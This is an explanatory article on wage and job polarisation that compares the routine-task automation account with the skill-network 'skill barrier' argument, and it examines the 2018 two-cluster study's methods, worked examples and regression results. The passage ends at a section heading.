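# Skill polarisation as an explanation of occupational and industry wage polarisation

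## What wage polarisation is and how the automation of routine work explains it

Wage polarisation occurs when wages at the top and bottom both rise relative to wages in the middle, though people also use "polarisation" to mean other things. The usual explanation is automation. Computers took over clerical and factory work that follows fixed rules, and much of that work was in the middle of the pay scale. A newer explanation starts from workers' skills. Researchers who map which skills jobs require together have found two loosely connected groups of skills, one well paid and one badly paid, and some of them argue that workers with the badly paid skills cannot move into the well-paid group.

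### Four changes that are easy to confuse

Job polarisation means that high-paid and low-paid occupations each employ a growing share of workers, while middle-paid occupations employ a shrinking share. Britain is a clear but uneven example. Salvatori (2018), in *The anatomy of job polarisation in the UK*, ranked British occupations by their 1979 pay and tracked them to 2012. The share of employment in middle-paid occupations fell by 19 percentage points, while the share in the best-paid occupations rose by 16 points and the share in the worst-paid by only 3. Hunt and Nunn (2019), in *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, point out that some researchers use a looser definition, which requires only that the middle does worse than both ends. The stricter definition is more useful, because the looser one can be met even when the low-paid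 share is shrinking.

Wage polarisation concerns what the jobs pay. The table gives hourly wages at the start and end of a decade for three jobs in two imaginary economies that begin alike.

| | Low-paid job | Middle-paid job | High-paid job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, both economies | $10 | $20 | $40 |
| Ten years later, economy A | $12 | $21 | $48 |
| Ten years later, economy B | $10 | $22 | $50 |

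In economy A the low and high wages both rise by 20 per cent and the middle wage by 5 per cent. The low wage therefore goes from 50 to 57 per cent of the middle wage, and the high wage from twice the middle wage to nearly 2.3 times. This is wage polarisation, even though the high wage is still four times the low wage.

In economy B the ratio of the top wage to the bottom wage rises from four to five. The low-paid worker's wage falls from 50 to 45 per cent of the middle wage, so this is only a widening gap between top and bottom, although people often call it polarisation too. The table doesn't show how many people hold each job, so we can't tell from it whether either economy has had job polarisation.

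Economists measure pay gaps in the upper and lower halves of the pay scale separately because they can change independently. They compare the worker at the 90th percentile, who earns more than 90 per cent of the others, with the median worker, and the median worker with the one at the 10th percentile. Hunt and Nunn report that in the United States the upper gap grew steadily from 1973 to 2018. The lower gap grew a great deal in the 1980s and then settled slightly below its 1987 peak.

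Those percentiles rank individual workers. To measure occupational wage polarisation, researchers instead rank occupations by initial pay and check whether average pay rose at both ends relative to the middle. The two measures can give very different results because pay varies widely within occupations. In 1983, only three of 330 detailed American occupations had average pay at or below the 10th percentile of individual wages. Hunt and Nunn also calculate that 86 per cent of the growth in American wage inequality between 1973 and 2018 occurred within occupations. Even fully explaining why average wages diverged between occupations would therefore leave most of the rise in inequality unexplained.

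Industry wage polarisation is a widening gap in average pay between high-paying and low-paying industries. It can happen without a change in anyone's wage. Suppose a software company employs ten engineers at $40 an hour and ten cleaners at $10, an average of $25. If the company outsources its cleaning to a contractor who hires the same cleaners at the same wage, average pay at the software company rises to $40, and the cleaners now count towards a low-paying industry.

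### How cheap computers could hollow out the middle

The automation argument depends on a distinction between tasks and skills. A task is a piece of work that a job requires, such as reconciling a set of accounts. A skill is a capability that the worker uses to do the task, in this case arithmetic, and keeps when changing jobs. Machines take over tasks. Once software reconciles the accounts, a bookkeeper is as good at arithmetic as before, but fewer employers need that skill.

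Around 2000, economists knew that firms and industries with more computers also employed more graduates, and many called this skill-biased technical change. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) accepted the critics' complaint that the phrase only labels the correlation. They asked what computers do, and answered that computers carry out tasks whose rules someone can write down in full. They called these tasks routine.

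Routine in this sense does not mean easy. Keeping records and doing calculations takes some schooling, and both are routine. Driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque are minor matters for most adults, yet Autor and colleagues classed both as nonroutine, because in 2003 nobody could state the rules well enough to program them. (Machines can now do both, so the boundary belongs to its date.)

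They also split tasks into manual work and work with information. They expect computers to replace workers in routine tasks of both kinds, such as repetitive assembly and bank telling, and to make workers more productive in nonroutine work with information, such as medical diagnosis, legal writing or managing people. They expect computers to have little effect on nonroutine manual work, such as cleaning and truck driving.

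A small model shows how this changes wages. The economy makes its output, Q, from routine and nonroutine work:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

R is routine labour, N is nonroutine labour, C is computer capital, and β is the weight of nonroutine work, between 0 and 1. The model adds routine labour and computers together, which assumes that an employer does not care which of them does the job. Routine work therefore cannot pay more than a computer costs for the same work, and when computers get 10 per cent cheaper the routine wage falls by 10 per cent. Nonroutine workers gain because they have more routine input to work with. For example, a lawyer who can search every relevant case does better legal research. If β is one half, the same 10 per cent fall in the price of computers raises the nonroutine wage by about 11 per cent and the ratio of nonroutine to routine pay by about 23 per cent. Workers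 who were close to indifferent between the two kinds of work switch to nonroutine work.

Autor and colleagues wanted to explain the rising demand for graduates, and their model is not yet a theory of polarisation. It has only two kinds of labour, and its equations leave out nonroutine manual work. Salvatori credits Goos and Manning with first connecting the idea to job polarisation, in a study of Britain. They added the observation that routine tasks are found mostly in middle-paid occupations.

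The routine-biased account starts with cheaper computing power, whose price has fallen by a factor of more than a trillion in the estimate that Autor and colleagues cite. Firms buy machines to do the filing, calculating, sorting and assembling that clerks and production workers used to do. Demand for those workers falls, which reduces their numbers and their pay, while demand for managers and professionals rises. Cleaners, cooks and security guards keep their jobs because no program can do the work. Many of the displaced clerks and machine operators end up competing for these low-paid jobs.

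Daron Acemoglu and David Autor set out the standard formal version of this account in a 2011 handbook chapter. They rank tasks by complexity and divide workers into low-, medium- and high-skilled groups, each doing the range of tasks in which it has a comparative advantage. When new machines take over some of the tasks in the middle, medium-skilled workers' pay falls relative to that of both other groups, and some of these workers move into tasks on either side. The effect on high-skilled pay relative to low-skilled pay depends on which group's tasks the displaced workers can take on more easily. For example, if former clerks are better suited to cleaning than to managing, low-skilled pay falls relative to high-skilled pay.

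The automation explanation is weakest on the pay of the worst-paid jobs. Displaced workers who crowd into these jobs push wages down, but Hunt and Nunn note that a growing number of well-paid people may buy more restaurant meals and cleaning, which would push wages up. They conclude that the net effect on low wages could go either way. The explanation therefore implies job polarisation much more firmly than wage polarisation. In the research that Salvatori reviewed in 2018, the two had appeared together only in the United States in the 1990s.

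### Where the data come from

Most American research on the skills that jobs require uses O*NET, a public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It covers 923 occupations and rates the importance (from 1 to 5) and required level (from 0 to 7) of many skills, abilities and kinds of knowledge in each. O*NET's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* illustrates the difference between importance and level with speaking, which is important for both lawyers and paralegals, although lawyers score 70 and paralegals 54 on a level scale converted to run from 0 to 100. According to O*NET documents, trained analysts rate the skills and abilities after reading what people in the occupation have reported about their work.

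O*NET's ratings describe jobs rather than individual workers, so its data can't distinguish a physics graduate who waits tables from any other waiter. O*NET also lists skills such as negotiation separately from abilities such as finger dexterity, while researchers who build skill networks call all of them skills. The categories change over time. A reorganisation in May 2026, described in O*NET's *What's New?*, came with a document to help researchers match the new terms to the old, and the current files divide much of the old skills list into "essential" and "transferable" skills.

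Tasks and skills are harder to tell apart in the data than in their definitions. Autor and colleagues measured routine manual tasks by the finger dexterity each job required, using the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, O*NET's predecessor. An economist may therefore read a high dexterity rating as a sign that a machine could do the work, while a network researcher reads it as a skill that the worker has and may be unable to replace with a better one.

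The main American source on wages and job changes is the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey that the Census Bureau conducts with the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Interviewers contact a household for four months in a row, stop for eight, and return for another four, so researchers can compare a person's occupation in one month with their occupation a month or a year later. But interviewers return to the address rather than follow the person, so anyone who moves house to take a new job drops out. The Census Bureau also redefines its occupation codes from time to time, which can make the data show changes that didn't happen. Hunt and Nunn attribute the apparent earlier growth of low-paid occupations to a redefinition in 2000.

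### Networks and clusters

A network is a set of points with links between some of them, such as an airline's route map, where the points are airports and the links are flights. In a skill network, the points are skills, and researchers link two skills when the same occupations tend to require both. Negotiation would have a strong link to persuasion but a weak link, or none, to stamina.

A cluster is a group of points with many or strong links to one another and few or weak links to the rest. Suppose that negotiation, persuasion and writing are strongly linked to one another, that stamina, manual dexterity and peripheral vision are too, and that a single weak link joins the two groups. That network has two clusters. In a real network of a hundred or more skills, researchers find the clusters with an algorithm that uses only the links and has no information about what the skills are.

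Skill polarisation is the division of a skill network into two dense clusters with few links between them. Unlike job and wage polarisation, which are changes over time, it is a pattern in the skills that jobs require at one moment. A country could have had it for a century without its wages changing.

### The question the routine-biased account leaves open

Even if every step of the routine-biased account is correct, we still need to explain why displaced clerks, and cleaners and cooks who were already badly paid, do not move into high-paid jobs, even though those jobs are multiplying and pay better than ever. If enough of them did, competition would hold down pay at the top, and employers short of cleaners would have to offer more.

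In the model of Autor and colleagues, workers can move between routine and nonroutine work. Each worker has a fixed productivity in each and does whichever pays more, switching instantly and at no cost. Autor and colleagues chose this set-up so that the supply of workers to each kind of task would respond to wages. They note in passing that cheaper computers would still change what each task is worth if workers could not switch.

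Actual workers are presumably somewhere between those extremes. They could be held back by the price of a degree, a licensing rule, the distance to the cities where the good jobs are, or employers who will not consider them. Alabdulkareem's *Unpacking the polarization of workplace skills* identifies the skills themselves as the obstacle, and describes low-skill workers as "stuck" with the skills that low-wage jobs use.

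## The argument that low-paid workers are held back by the skills they have

The argument that skills keep people in badly paid jobs, or the skill-barrier argument for short, combines four claims:

1. The skills that jobs require form two groups, socio-cognitive and sensory-physical, with few links between them.
2. Jobs that rely on socio-cognitive skills pay more.
3. People who change jobs mostly move to jobs that use skills they already have.
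4. People in sensory-physical jobs therefore stay in such jobs, and the gap in pay persists.

A waiter who wants to earn more could tend bar, which needs much the same skills, but the pay is similar. *The Complexity of the Future of Work* (Frank, 2019) reports that American waiters earned about $23,000 a year and bartenders $24,000. Sales engineers earned $107,000, but their work takes technical knowledge that waiters don't learn on the job. If the argument is right, waiters can easily move to jobs with similar pay but will hardly ever move to better-paid ones.

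Any of the four claims could be wrong even if the others are right. For example, two separate groups of skills could pay equally well, since pay also depends on how many people have each skill and how much employers want it. Loggers rely heavily on sensory-physical skills but earn more than those skills would predict. Alabdulkareem told El-Showk (2018), in *The Skill Trap*, that this was because the work is dangerous. Across all occupations, Frank found a correlation of 0.42 between the average wage and the cognitive share, the fraction of an occupation's total skill ratings that falls on socio-cognitive skills. The claim about pay therefore holds on average but has many exceptions, since cognitive share alone accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in pay between occupations.

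The claim about job moves could also be true without anyone being stuck. Accountants mostly move to other accounting jobs, and few people would call them trapped. They may like the work, or hear about vacancies from former colleagues. A cleaner who could do office work but has never heard of an opening looks the same in the records as a cleaner who couldn't do it. To show that skills are the obstacle, researchers need to know what happens when only a worker's skills change.

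Whether the pay gap persists also depends on how wages respond to the number of low-paid workers who do move into better-paid jobs. A worked example below adds this wage response to the argument.

### How firmly its supporters hold it

Alabdulkareem and five co-authors, who mapped the two groups of skills in 2018, offered their results as "a new explanation for the persistence of occupational polarization". This would explain why polarisation lasts, but polarisation may have first appeared for a different reason.

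The team made broader claims when it presented the work to other audiences. Three months after the study came out, its joint lead author Morgan Frank gave a talk, *Unpacking complexity in workplace skills* (Frank, 2018). His slides put the heading "Skill polarization explains occupational polarization" above the correlation between pay and cognitive share. That correlation describes pay at one moment, so it can't show whether the pay gap was growing.

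In the MIT Media Lab blog post *Skillscape*, the team called skill polarisation "an underlying mechanism for job polarization". In a news item from the same laboratory, *Distinct workplace skills could explain disappearance of US middle class*, co-author Iyad Rahwan described "only a narrow bridge of generic skills" between the two groups. Alabdulkareem compared the result to a ladder with many of its middle rungs missing.

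Frank was more cautious in a 2019 doctoral thesis that includes a version of the study. Frank wrote that the analysis can't show whether skill polarisation causes occupational polarisation or the reverse, and that automation and offshoring (moving work abroad) probably contribute to both. Frank also called the idea that the skill network limits workers' moves "not directly testable", because nobody knows exactly how workers adapt or how their adaptation interacts with the rest of the market.

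The team therefore tested three predictions of the idea. Workers, occupations and cities should tend to acquire skills close to the ones they already use. People should tend to move between jobs in the same group. And because workers get held up on the way to socio-cognitive jobs, employment should bunch below some level of cognitive share. The team reported support for all three, but none of them concerns a change in pay. The bunching is also weak evidence of a bottleneck, since it would also appear if employers had a lot of those jobs to fill.

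Outside economists have endorsed parts of the argument. David Autor, who helped develop the routine-biased account, told El-Showk that the two clusters seemed to be "a pervasive and robust feature of the data". His comment supports the claim about groups of skills, which does not imply that workers are stuck. Frank MacCrory, an economist at Fordham University, went further, saying the research offered "a plausible how and why" for polarisation.

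### The version that includes industries

Stephany and Teutloff (2023) summarise the 2018 study in one sentence of *What is the Price of a Skill?*, a paper about what individual skills are worth to online freelancers. They write that skill polarisation can describe much of the polarisation "across industries and occupations", and that the workers concerned are stuck in a low-value part of the skill network, far from the central skills that would let them move to better-paid occupations.

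This summary adds industries, but the 2018 study did not compare pay between industries. It analysed skills, occupations, cities and individual workers. Industries come up only as background, for example in a mention of earlier research on how cities build on related industries. The claim that skill polarisation explains industry wage polarisation therefore needs separate evidence, and Stephany and Teutloff mention the claim only in reviewing earlier work.

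Stephany and Teutloff's summary also changes the main obstacle from the gap between two clusters to distance from central skills, meaning skills with many or strong links to others. There is a hint of this in the 2018 study, which includes a measure of how strongly each skill is linked to all the others and the expectation that well-connected skills would help people move. But the two obstacles are different. A warehouse worker could cross the gap by learning a socio-cognitive skill that has few links, yet still not gain access to many other jobs. It is also possible to learn a well-connected skill and remain mostly on the sensory-physical side.

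The difference affects what a training programme should teach. If the gap between clusters matters more, the programme should teach socio-cognitive skills in general. If distance from central skills matters more, it should teach the few skills that combine with the most others, whichever cluster they are in.

### Three groups of workers and one new machine

A small example shows how a barrier to moving between jobs affects pay. Suppose an economy has three groups of workers, and each group's wage equals what employers spend on its work divided by the number of workers in it. Employers spend 600 on 30 service workers, 1,200 on 40 routine workers and 1,500 on 30 cognitive workers, so the wages are 20, 30 and 50. Employers then buy machines to do half of the routine work, and their spending on routine workers falls to 600.

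What happens to wages depends on who can move.

| | Service wage | Routine wage | Cognitive wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can move, before automation | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Nobody can move, after automation | 20 | 15 | 50 |
| Routine workers can move only into service, after automation | 17.1 | 17.1 | 50 |
| Everyone can move freely, before automation | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Everyone can move freely, after automation | 27 | 27 | 27 |

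If nobody can move, the routine workers bear the whole loss and their wage halves. If they can move into service work but not cognitive work, five of the 40 move. The 70 routine and service workers then share 1,200 of spending, and nobody gains by moving further. If everyone can move freely, people leave the worse-paid work until all wages are equal, and automation costs each worker the same amount.

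When routine workers can move only downwards, service workers earn 14 per cent less than before, even though no machine has replaced them. Employers spend the same amount on service work, but more people now share the money. Cognitive workers still earn 50, because the displaced workers can't compete with them. A barrier at the top therefore makes crowding at the bottom worse, which is the skill-barrier argument's main addition to the routine-biased account.

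The example also shows that a barrier to moving between types of work affects whether automation changes pay or the number of jobs. If workers can move freely, automation causes job polarisation, but pay stays equal across the three groups. The number of people in service work rises from about 18 to 22 and in cognitive work from about 45 to 56, while the number in routine work falls from about 36 to 22. If nobody can move, each group keeps its workers and automation causes wage polarisation instead. The service wage goes from two thirds of the routine wage to four thirds of it, and the cognitive wage from 1.7 times the routine wage to 3.3 times.

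The two explanations can therefore complement each other. Automation explains why demand for routine work fell, and the skill barrier could explain why displaced workers did not spread evenly across the other jobs. Frank and his 2018 co-authors seem to accept this. In their blog post, the MIT Media Lab researchers describe offshoring and automation as removing rungs from the career ladder.

Among other simplifications, the example holds spending on cognitive work constant, whereas the routine-biased account implies that cheaper machines increase demand for it. If that spending rose from 1,500 to 1,800 and a barrier kept new workers out, the extra demand would raise the wage of existing cognitive workers to 60.

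### A gap in pay and a change in the gap

In the version where nobody can move, cognitive workers earn two and a half times as much as service workers every year until automation begins. A fixed barrier maintains the wage gap but doesn't widen it, so it can't explain wage polarisation alone. For the gap to grow, there must be a shock such as automation or a change in the height of the barrier.

To explain even a lasting gap, the barrier has to keep young people as well as existing workers out of better-paid work. Suppose that nobody in the example ever changes group, but one worker in forty retires from each group every year and the newcomers who replace them choose their group freely. No newcomer would choose service work while it paid less than the alternatives, so within about twenty years, without any automation, the service group would shrink from 30 workers to 18 and all three wages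 would reach 33.

People entering the workforce have no skills from a previous job to hold them back. For the gap to last across generations, something else, such as poor schooling or the price of a degree, must keep many of them out of well-paid work. The MIT Media Lab post acknowledges that education largely determines where people start their careers, but it concentrates on mid-career workers, who are generally unwilling to go back to school. MacCrory observed that the skills connecting low-paid and high-paid occupations are basic ones taught in secondary school. If that is right, part of the apparent barrier between jobs is a difference in what people learned before they started work.

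Newcomers may also explain how well-paid work could grow despite a skill barrier. Britain's best-paid occupations grew so much after 1979 that a great many people must have entered them. This growth is compatible with a skill barrier if most of them were new graduates, but harder to reconcile with one if many were former clerks and machine operators.

A rising skill barrier could produce a trend towards polarisation even without automation, and some recent studies suggest that the barrier has been rising. In *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital*, Hosseinioun and colleagues (2025) found that dependencies between skills, such as that of calculus on arithmetic, had become more pronounced over the past decade, "potentially raising new barriers to upward mobility". A Max Planck Institute for Human Development research summary, *Longitudinal Complex Dynamics of Labor Markets Reveal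 Increasing Polarization*, describes a growing separation between cognitive and physical jobs, measured by how similar their tasks are, which "could constrain" workers who want to move.

Cantillan and Bucca (2026), in *Structurally Conditioned Diffusion Reproduces Skills-Based Stratification*, suggest how the barrier might sustain itself. They tracked 161 skills across 873 American occupations from 2015 to 2024. For each skill, they paired occupations that already relied on it unusually heavily with occupations that did not, and checked whether the second occupation in each pair came to rely on it that heavily too. Socio-cognitive requirements spread to better-paid occupations in 20.7 per cent of cases and to worse-paid ones in 14.9 per cent. Sensory-physical requirements spread to better-paid occupations in 10.3 per cent of cases and to worse-paid ones in 19.5 per cent.

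Their explanation is that well-paid occupations already use skills that complement a new socio-cognitive requirement, but have little use for an extra physical one. If this continued, well-paid jobs would rely more on socio-cognitive skills and low-paid jobs more on physical ones, so workers would need to learn more new skills to move from one to the other.

However, these percentages overstate how lopsided the process is. After Cantillan and Bucca adjusted for how different the occupations were initially, socio-cognitive requirements spread roughly as readily upwards as downwards. Only physical requirements still tended to spread in one direction, downwards.

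Their data also describe jobs, and a change in a job can help the person who holds it. They mention that nursing occupations took on more work with clinical information systems, which administrative jobs in healthcare had long required. A nurse who learns to use those systems at work gains a socio-cognitive skill without changing occupation, and may find it easier to move into administration. The same change would make it harder for a hospital porter to become a nurse.

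Cantillan and Bucca's data begin in 2015, and the increase that Hosseinioun and colleagues report is from the past decade. A barrier that rose that recently can't have caused the American wage polarisation of the 1990s, though it might help explain what happens next.

A rising barrier to cognitive work might not even produce wage polarisation. Suppose there is no automation in the three-group economy, but cognitive work becomes harder to enter. Five cognitive workers retire, and the five newcomers who would have replaced them go into service work instead. The cognitive wage rises from 50 to 60, the service wage falls to 17.1 and the routine wage stays at 30. This is not wage polarisation, because the service wage has fallen relative to the routine wage. A rising barrier would produce wage polarisation only if most of the people it shut out went into middle-paid work and pushed down wages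 there.

### Where the two explanations predict different things

Both explanations could be partly right, so evidence that fits one doesn't refute the other. But they lead to different predictions.

| | If the skill barrier matters most | If the automation of routine tasks matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Job moves | Few people cross from sensory-physical to socio-cognitive jobs, whether or not automation is rapid | More people leave routine jobs when automation speeds up |
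| Training | Workers who learn socio-cognitive skills get better-paid jobs | Training helps if it leads to work that machines can't do |
| Pay at the bottom | Stays low, and falls if displaced workers crowd in | Rises relative to the middle, but could rise or fall in itself |
| Pay between industries | Follows the skills each industry uses, and diverges if those skills do | Changes most where many jobs are routine |

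For job moves, the most informative comparison is between displaced clerks and displaced machine operators. Both did routine work, so the routine-biased account explains their losses in much the same way. Under the skill-barrier argument, clerks should be closer to well-paid office work, because they have spent years reading, writing and calculating, while machine operators' main skills are dexterity and control of equipment. If clerks and machine operators of similar age and education did equally badly after losing their jobs, the skills they had used at work would seem to matter less than the argument requires.

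Finding that few people move from physical to cognitive jobs would do little to distinguish the skill-barrier argument from the routine-biased account, which is consistent with that finding and, in its standard form, already assumes that workers are better at some tasks than others. To explain a trend, the skill-barrier argument also needs evidence either that these moves have become rarer or that the same low rate of movement began to matter more after a shock.

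Training can show whether a lack of skills or some other obstacle holds low-paid workers back. If workers learn socio-cognitive skills and employers still won't hire them, another obstacle, such as a missing qualification, may matter more. Training can also help distinguish the skill barrier from the effects of automation, if some courses prepare people for routine jobs that use familiar skills. Such courses should be easy to complete, and their graduates should find work quickly, but the routine-biased account implies that their new jobs will also be vulnerable to automation.

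How much each person gains from training also depends on how many people are trained. In the three-group economy before automation, one service worker who learned to do cognitive work would earn about 48 instead of 20. That is slightly less than cognitive workers earned before, because an extra worker lowers the wage for the whole group. If enough people learned, all wages would end up at 33. A small successful trial can therefore show that skills were holding its participants back, but its results will overstate what each person would gain from a national programme.

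The routine-biased account predicts the relative wages of low-paid workers more clearly than their wage levels. Lee and Shin, in *Horizontal and Vertical Polarization*, model an economy in which technology improves fastest in middle-skill tasks. The share of workers in lower-skill occupations rises, and so does their pay relative to that of middle-skill workers. In the three-group economy, too, service pay catches up with routine pay after automation, even when crowding reduces service pay from 20 to 17.1. A rise in low pay relative to middle pay is therefore a sign of automation, but it provides little evidence about whether low-paid workers are held back by their skills.

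Crowding into low-paid jobs would be better evidence of a skill barrier. This could be tested by comparing a city where machines mostly replaced factory workers with one where software mostly replaced clerks. If skills are the obstacle, more of the displaced factory workers should end up in cleaning and kitchen work, and pay in those jobs should fall further in their city. If displaced clerks crowded into the same jobs to the same extent, skill barriers would add little to the explanation.

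Both arguments explain pay differences between industries mainly by the kinds of jobs each industry has. The skill-barrier argument implies that differences in those jobs keep average pay unequal across industries, and that the gap grows if the skills industries use become less alike or if pay for those skills diverges. The routine-biased account implies larger changes in manufacturing than in services, because manufacturing relies more on middle-skill workers.

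Neither explanation accounts for a cleaner earning more at a software company than at a cleaning contractor for the same work. If such differences make up much of the growing pay gap between industries, the cause is probably how companies set pay or which workers they choose, and mapping the skills that occupations require will not reveal it.

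## The 2018 study that mapped skills as two clusters

In a study published in July 2018, Alabdulkareem and five co-authors claimed that the skills jobs require form two groups. Alabdulkareem built the skill network, and Morgan Frank ran most of the tests on it. Frank's thesis describes the method in full, and results in its appendices weaken some of the study's best-known claims.

### From ratings to a network

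The team took O*NET's importance ratings for 161 items in 672 occupations and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. The items include skills, abilities, subjects such as chemistry, and work activities such as handling and moving objects. Work activities are closer to tasks than to skills, so the skill network is partly a map of tasks.

Raw ratings don't show what is distinctive about a job, because almost every job involves some things, such as talking to supervisors and colleagues. The team therefore borrowed a measure called revealed comparative advantage, which economists use to find the goods in which a country's exports specialise. For occupation j and skill s, it is

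rca(j, s) = [onet(j, s) / Σ_s′ onet(j, s′)] / [Σ_j′ onet(j′, s) / Σ_j′,s′ onet(j′, s′)]

where onet(j, s) is the importance rating. The first bracket is the skill's share of all the ratings in that occupation, and the second is its share of all the ratings in all occupations. If negotiation makes up 2 per cent of a job's ratings and 1 per cent of ratings in general, the ratio is 2. When the ratio is above 1, the team counts the occupation as using the skill and sets e(j, s) to 1. Otherwise e(j, s) is 0.

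The strength of the link between two skills is then

θ(s, s′) = Σ_j e(j, s) × e(j, s′) / max(Σ_j e(j, s), Σ_j e(j, s′))

The numerator counts the occupations that use both skills, and the denominator counts those that use the more common of the two. Suppose 100 occupations use mathematics, 40 use programming and 30 use both. Then 75 per cent of the programming occupations use mathematics, and 30 per cent of the mathematics occupations use programming. θ is the lower figure, 0.3. Using the lower figure stops a very common skill from having a strong link to every rare one.

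The team found clusters with the Louvain algorithm, a standard method that moves skills between groups to raise a score called modularity. Modularity is the share of total link strength that falls inside the groups minus the share expected there by chance. The team did not have to set the number of groups in advance.

### Three occupations and four skills

The ratings in this table are invented. The ratio for each rating is in brackets.

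| | Negotiation | Mathematics | Manual dexterity | Stamina | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales engineer | 0.8 (1.71) | 0.8 (1.50) | 0.2 (0.38) | 0.2 (0.43) | 2.0 |
| Waiter | 0.4 (0.86) | 0.2 (0.38) | 0.6 (1.13) | 0.8 (1.71) | 2.0 |
| Electrician | 0.2 (0.43) | 0.6 (1.13) | 0.8 (1.50) | 0.4 (0.86) | 2.0 |
| All three | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 6.0 |

Negotiation makes up 0.8 of the sales engineer's total rating of 2.0, or 40 per cent. Across the three jobs it makes up 1.4 of 6.0, or 23 per cent. Dividing the first share by the second gives 1.71, which is above 1, so negotiation counts as a skill sales engineers use. Waiters negotiate a little, but negotiation makes up 20 per cent of their ratings, just below the average, so it doesn't count as a skill they use.

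By this test, sales engineers use negotiation and mathematics, waiters use dexterity and stamina, and electricians use mathematics and dexterity. One of the two occupations that use mathematics also uses negotiation, so the link between those skills is one half. The links between mathematics and dexterity and between dexterity and stamina are also one half. No occupation uses any other pair of skills together, so the remaining links are zero.

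The four skills therefore form a chain, from negotiation to mathematics to dexterity to stamina. Splitting the chain in the middle keeps two of the three links, or 67 per cent of link strength, within groups. Each group has half of all the link ends, so 50 per cent would fall within groups by chance. Modularity is the difference between these two shares, 0.17. Every other grouping scores lower, so the algorithm would report two clusters.

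The electrician supplies the only link between the pairs. Removing electricians and recalculating the ratios for the two remaining jobs raises the links within each pair to 1 and leaves no link between them.

### What the two clusters contain

The algorithm also produced two clusters from the real ratings. The larger, which the team named socio-cognitive, has 98 skills, including negotiation, writing and complex problem solving. The other, which they named sensory-physical, has the remaining 63, including stamina, peripheral vision and equipment maintenance.

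Some skills don't fit the name of their cluster. The sensory-physical cluster also contains physics, chemistry, engineering and technology design. The socio-cognitive cluster contains customer service and "assisting and caring for others", which are a large part of many low-paid jobs.

It also contains clerical knowledge and the processing and recording of information, so on this map displaced clerks start closer to well-paid work than displaced machine operators do.

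Frank tested whether the clusters could be due to chance by randomly shuffling the link strengths 100 times. The real network's modularity was 0.159, while the shuffled networks averaged about 0.023. This rules out a random pattern, but almost any orderly pattern would have higher modularity than a shuffled network, including three clusters or a gradual slope from physical to cognitive skills. In *Unraveling Human Capital Complexity*, Lee, Jeong and Lee (2025) find three groups in O*NET data.

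A modularity of 0.159 also shows that the two clusters are far from completely separate. Two equal clusters with no links between them would score 0.5. If the real clusters had equal shares of link strength, 50 per cent of the total would fall inside them by chance, so a score of 0.159 means that about 66 per cent did and 34 per cent ran between them. With unequal clusters, the share between them would be somewhat lower. The study's map of the network makes the clusters look more separate than they are because it leaves out links weaker than 0.6, which the algorithm included.

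David Autor called the clustering robust because the algorithm had no theory to guide it. He told El-Showk that the map is "built from the ground up". That is true of the algorithm but less true of the list it worked on, which people at O*NET drew up. The list has separate entries for mathematics, mathematical reasoning, number facility and knowledge of mathematics, and for repairing, equipment maintenance and the repair of mechanical equipment. A job that needs one skill in either group usually needs the others in that group, so these entries are strongly linked however the labour market works, and they make the clusters denser.

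Frank also added up each skill's links. Originality, critical thinking and written comprehension ranked near the top. Installation, food production and fine arts were near the bottom, but so were medicine and programming, which lead to some very well-paid jobs. The team didn't directly test its expectation that well-linked skills help people move.

### The cognitive share and pay

Written as a formula, the cognitive share of occupation j is

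cognitive(j) = Σ_(s in socio-cognitive) onet(j, s) / Σ_(all s) onet(j, s)

In the invented example, the socio-cognitive share is 0.8 for the sales engineer, 0.4 for the electrician and 0.3 for the waiter. The shares of real occupations are closer together. A job that needed all 161 skills equally would have a share of 0.61, because 98 of them are socio-cognitive. In Frank's data on people who changed jobs, the average starting share was 0.70, and even the one-sixth who started in the most physical jobs averaged 0.56. A job with a low share is therefore physical compared with other jobs, but most of its ratings may still fall on socio-cognitive skills.

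The correlation between the cognitive share and average pay is 0.417 in Frank's slides, which, squared, corresponds to about 17 per cent of the variation in pay. The slides' examples range from dishwashers on $18,000 a year and taxi drivers on $23,000 to chiropractors on $80,000 and chief executives on $166,000.

The other 83 per cent includes the loggers whose high pay Alabdulkareem attributed to danger. O*NET rates how much a job exposes people to hazardous conditions, but those ratings are not among the 161 items, so the model does not account for any extra pay for danger.

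Frank also ran regressions to estimate how much of the variation in pay several measures together account for. The routine share in this table is the fraction of a job's ratings that falls on items economists had classed as routine. Total ratings are the sum of a job's ratings on all 161 items.

| Measures in the regression | Variation in pay accounted for |
|---|---|
| Routine share | 12% |
| Cognitive share | 15% |
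| Routine share and cognitive share | 15% |
| Total ratings | 30% |
| Total ratings and routine share | 38% |
| Total ratings and cognitive share | 46% |
| Education | 12% |
| Total ratings, routine share and education | 42% |
| Total ratings, routine share, education and cognitive share | 49% |

The best single predictor is how much a job demands overall, which accounts for twice as much of the variation as the cognitive share does. This is a problem for an argument about two kinds of skill, because the network does not reflect overall demands. A job with half the sales engineer's ratings on every skill would have the same cognitive share of 0.8, although anyone could presumably learn it sooner.

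Still, the cognitive share adds some explanatory power. Combined with total ratings, it explains eight percentage points more of the variation than the routine share, and it adds seven points to a regression that already includes everything else in the table. In a separate regression, eight broad occupational groups, such as healthcare practitioners or service workers, accounted for 39 per cent of the variation, and adding the cognitive share raised that to 43 per cent.

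Once the cognitive share is in the regression, the routine share adds almost nothing. This is weaker evidence for the skill-barrier argument over the routine-work explanation than it looks, because the coefficients imply a correlation of about −0.88 between the two shares, which makes them nearly the same measure reversed. The overlap may come from which skills count as routine. A list elsewhere in the thesis, based on the work of Autor and colleagues, has twelve routine items, including finger dexterity and controlling machines, and nine of the twelve are in the sensory-physical cluster. A low-paid machine operator, for example, has a high routine share and a low cognitive share, so either explanation fits the operator's pay.

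Alabdulkareem told El-Showk that a job's skills predict its pay better than its educational requirements do. But education probably matters more than the 12 per cent in the table suggests, because the regressions measure it by the number of workers in an occupation at each level of schooling rather than the percentage. A large occupation in which few people have degrees can contain more graduates than a small profession in which everyone has one.

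### Rich and poor cities

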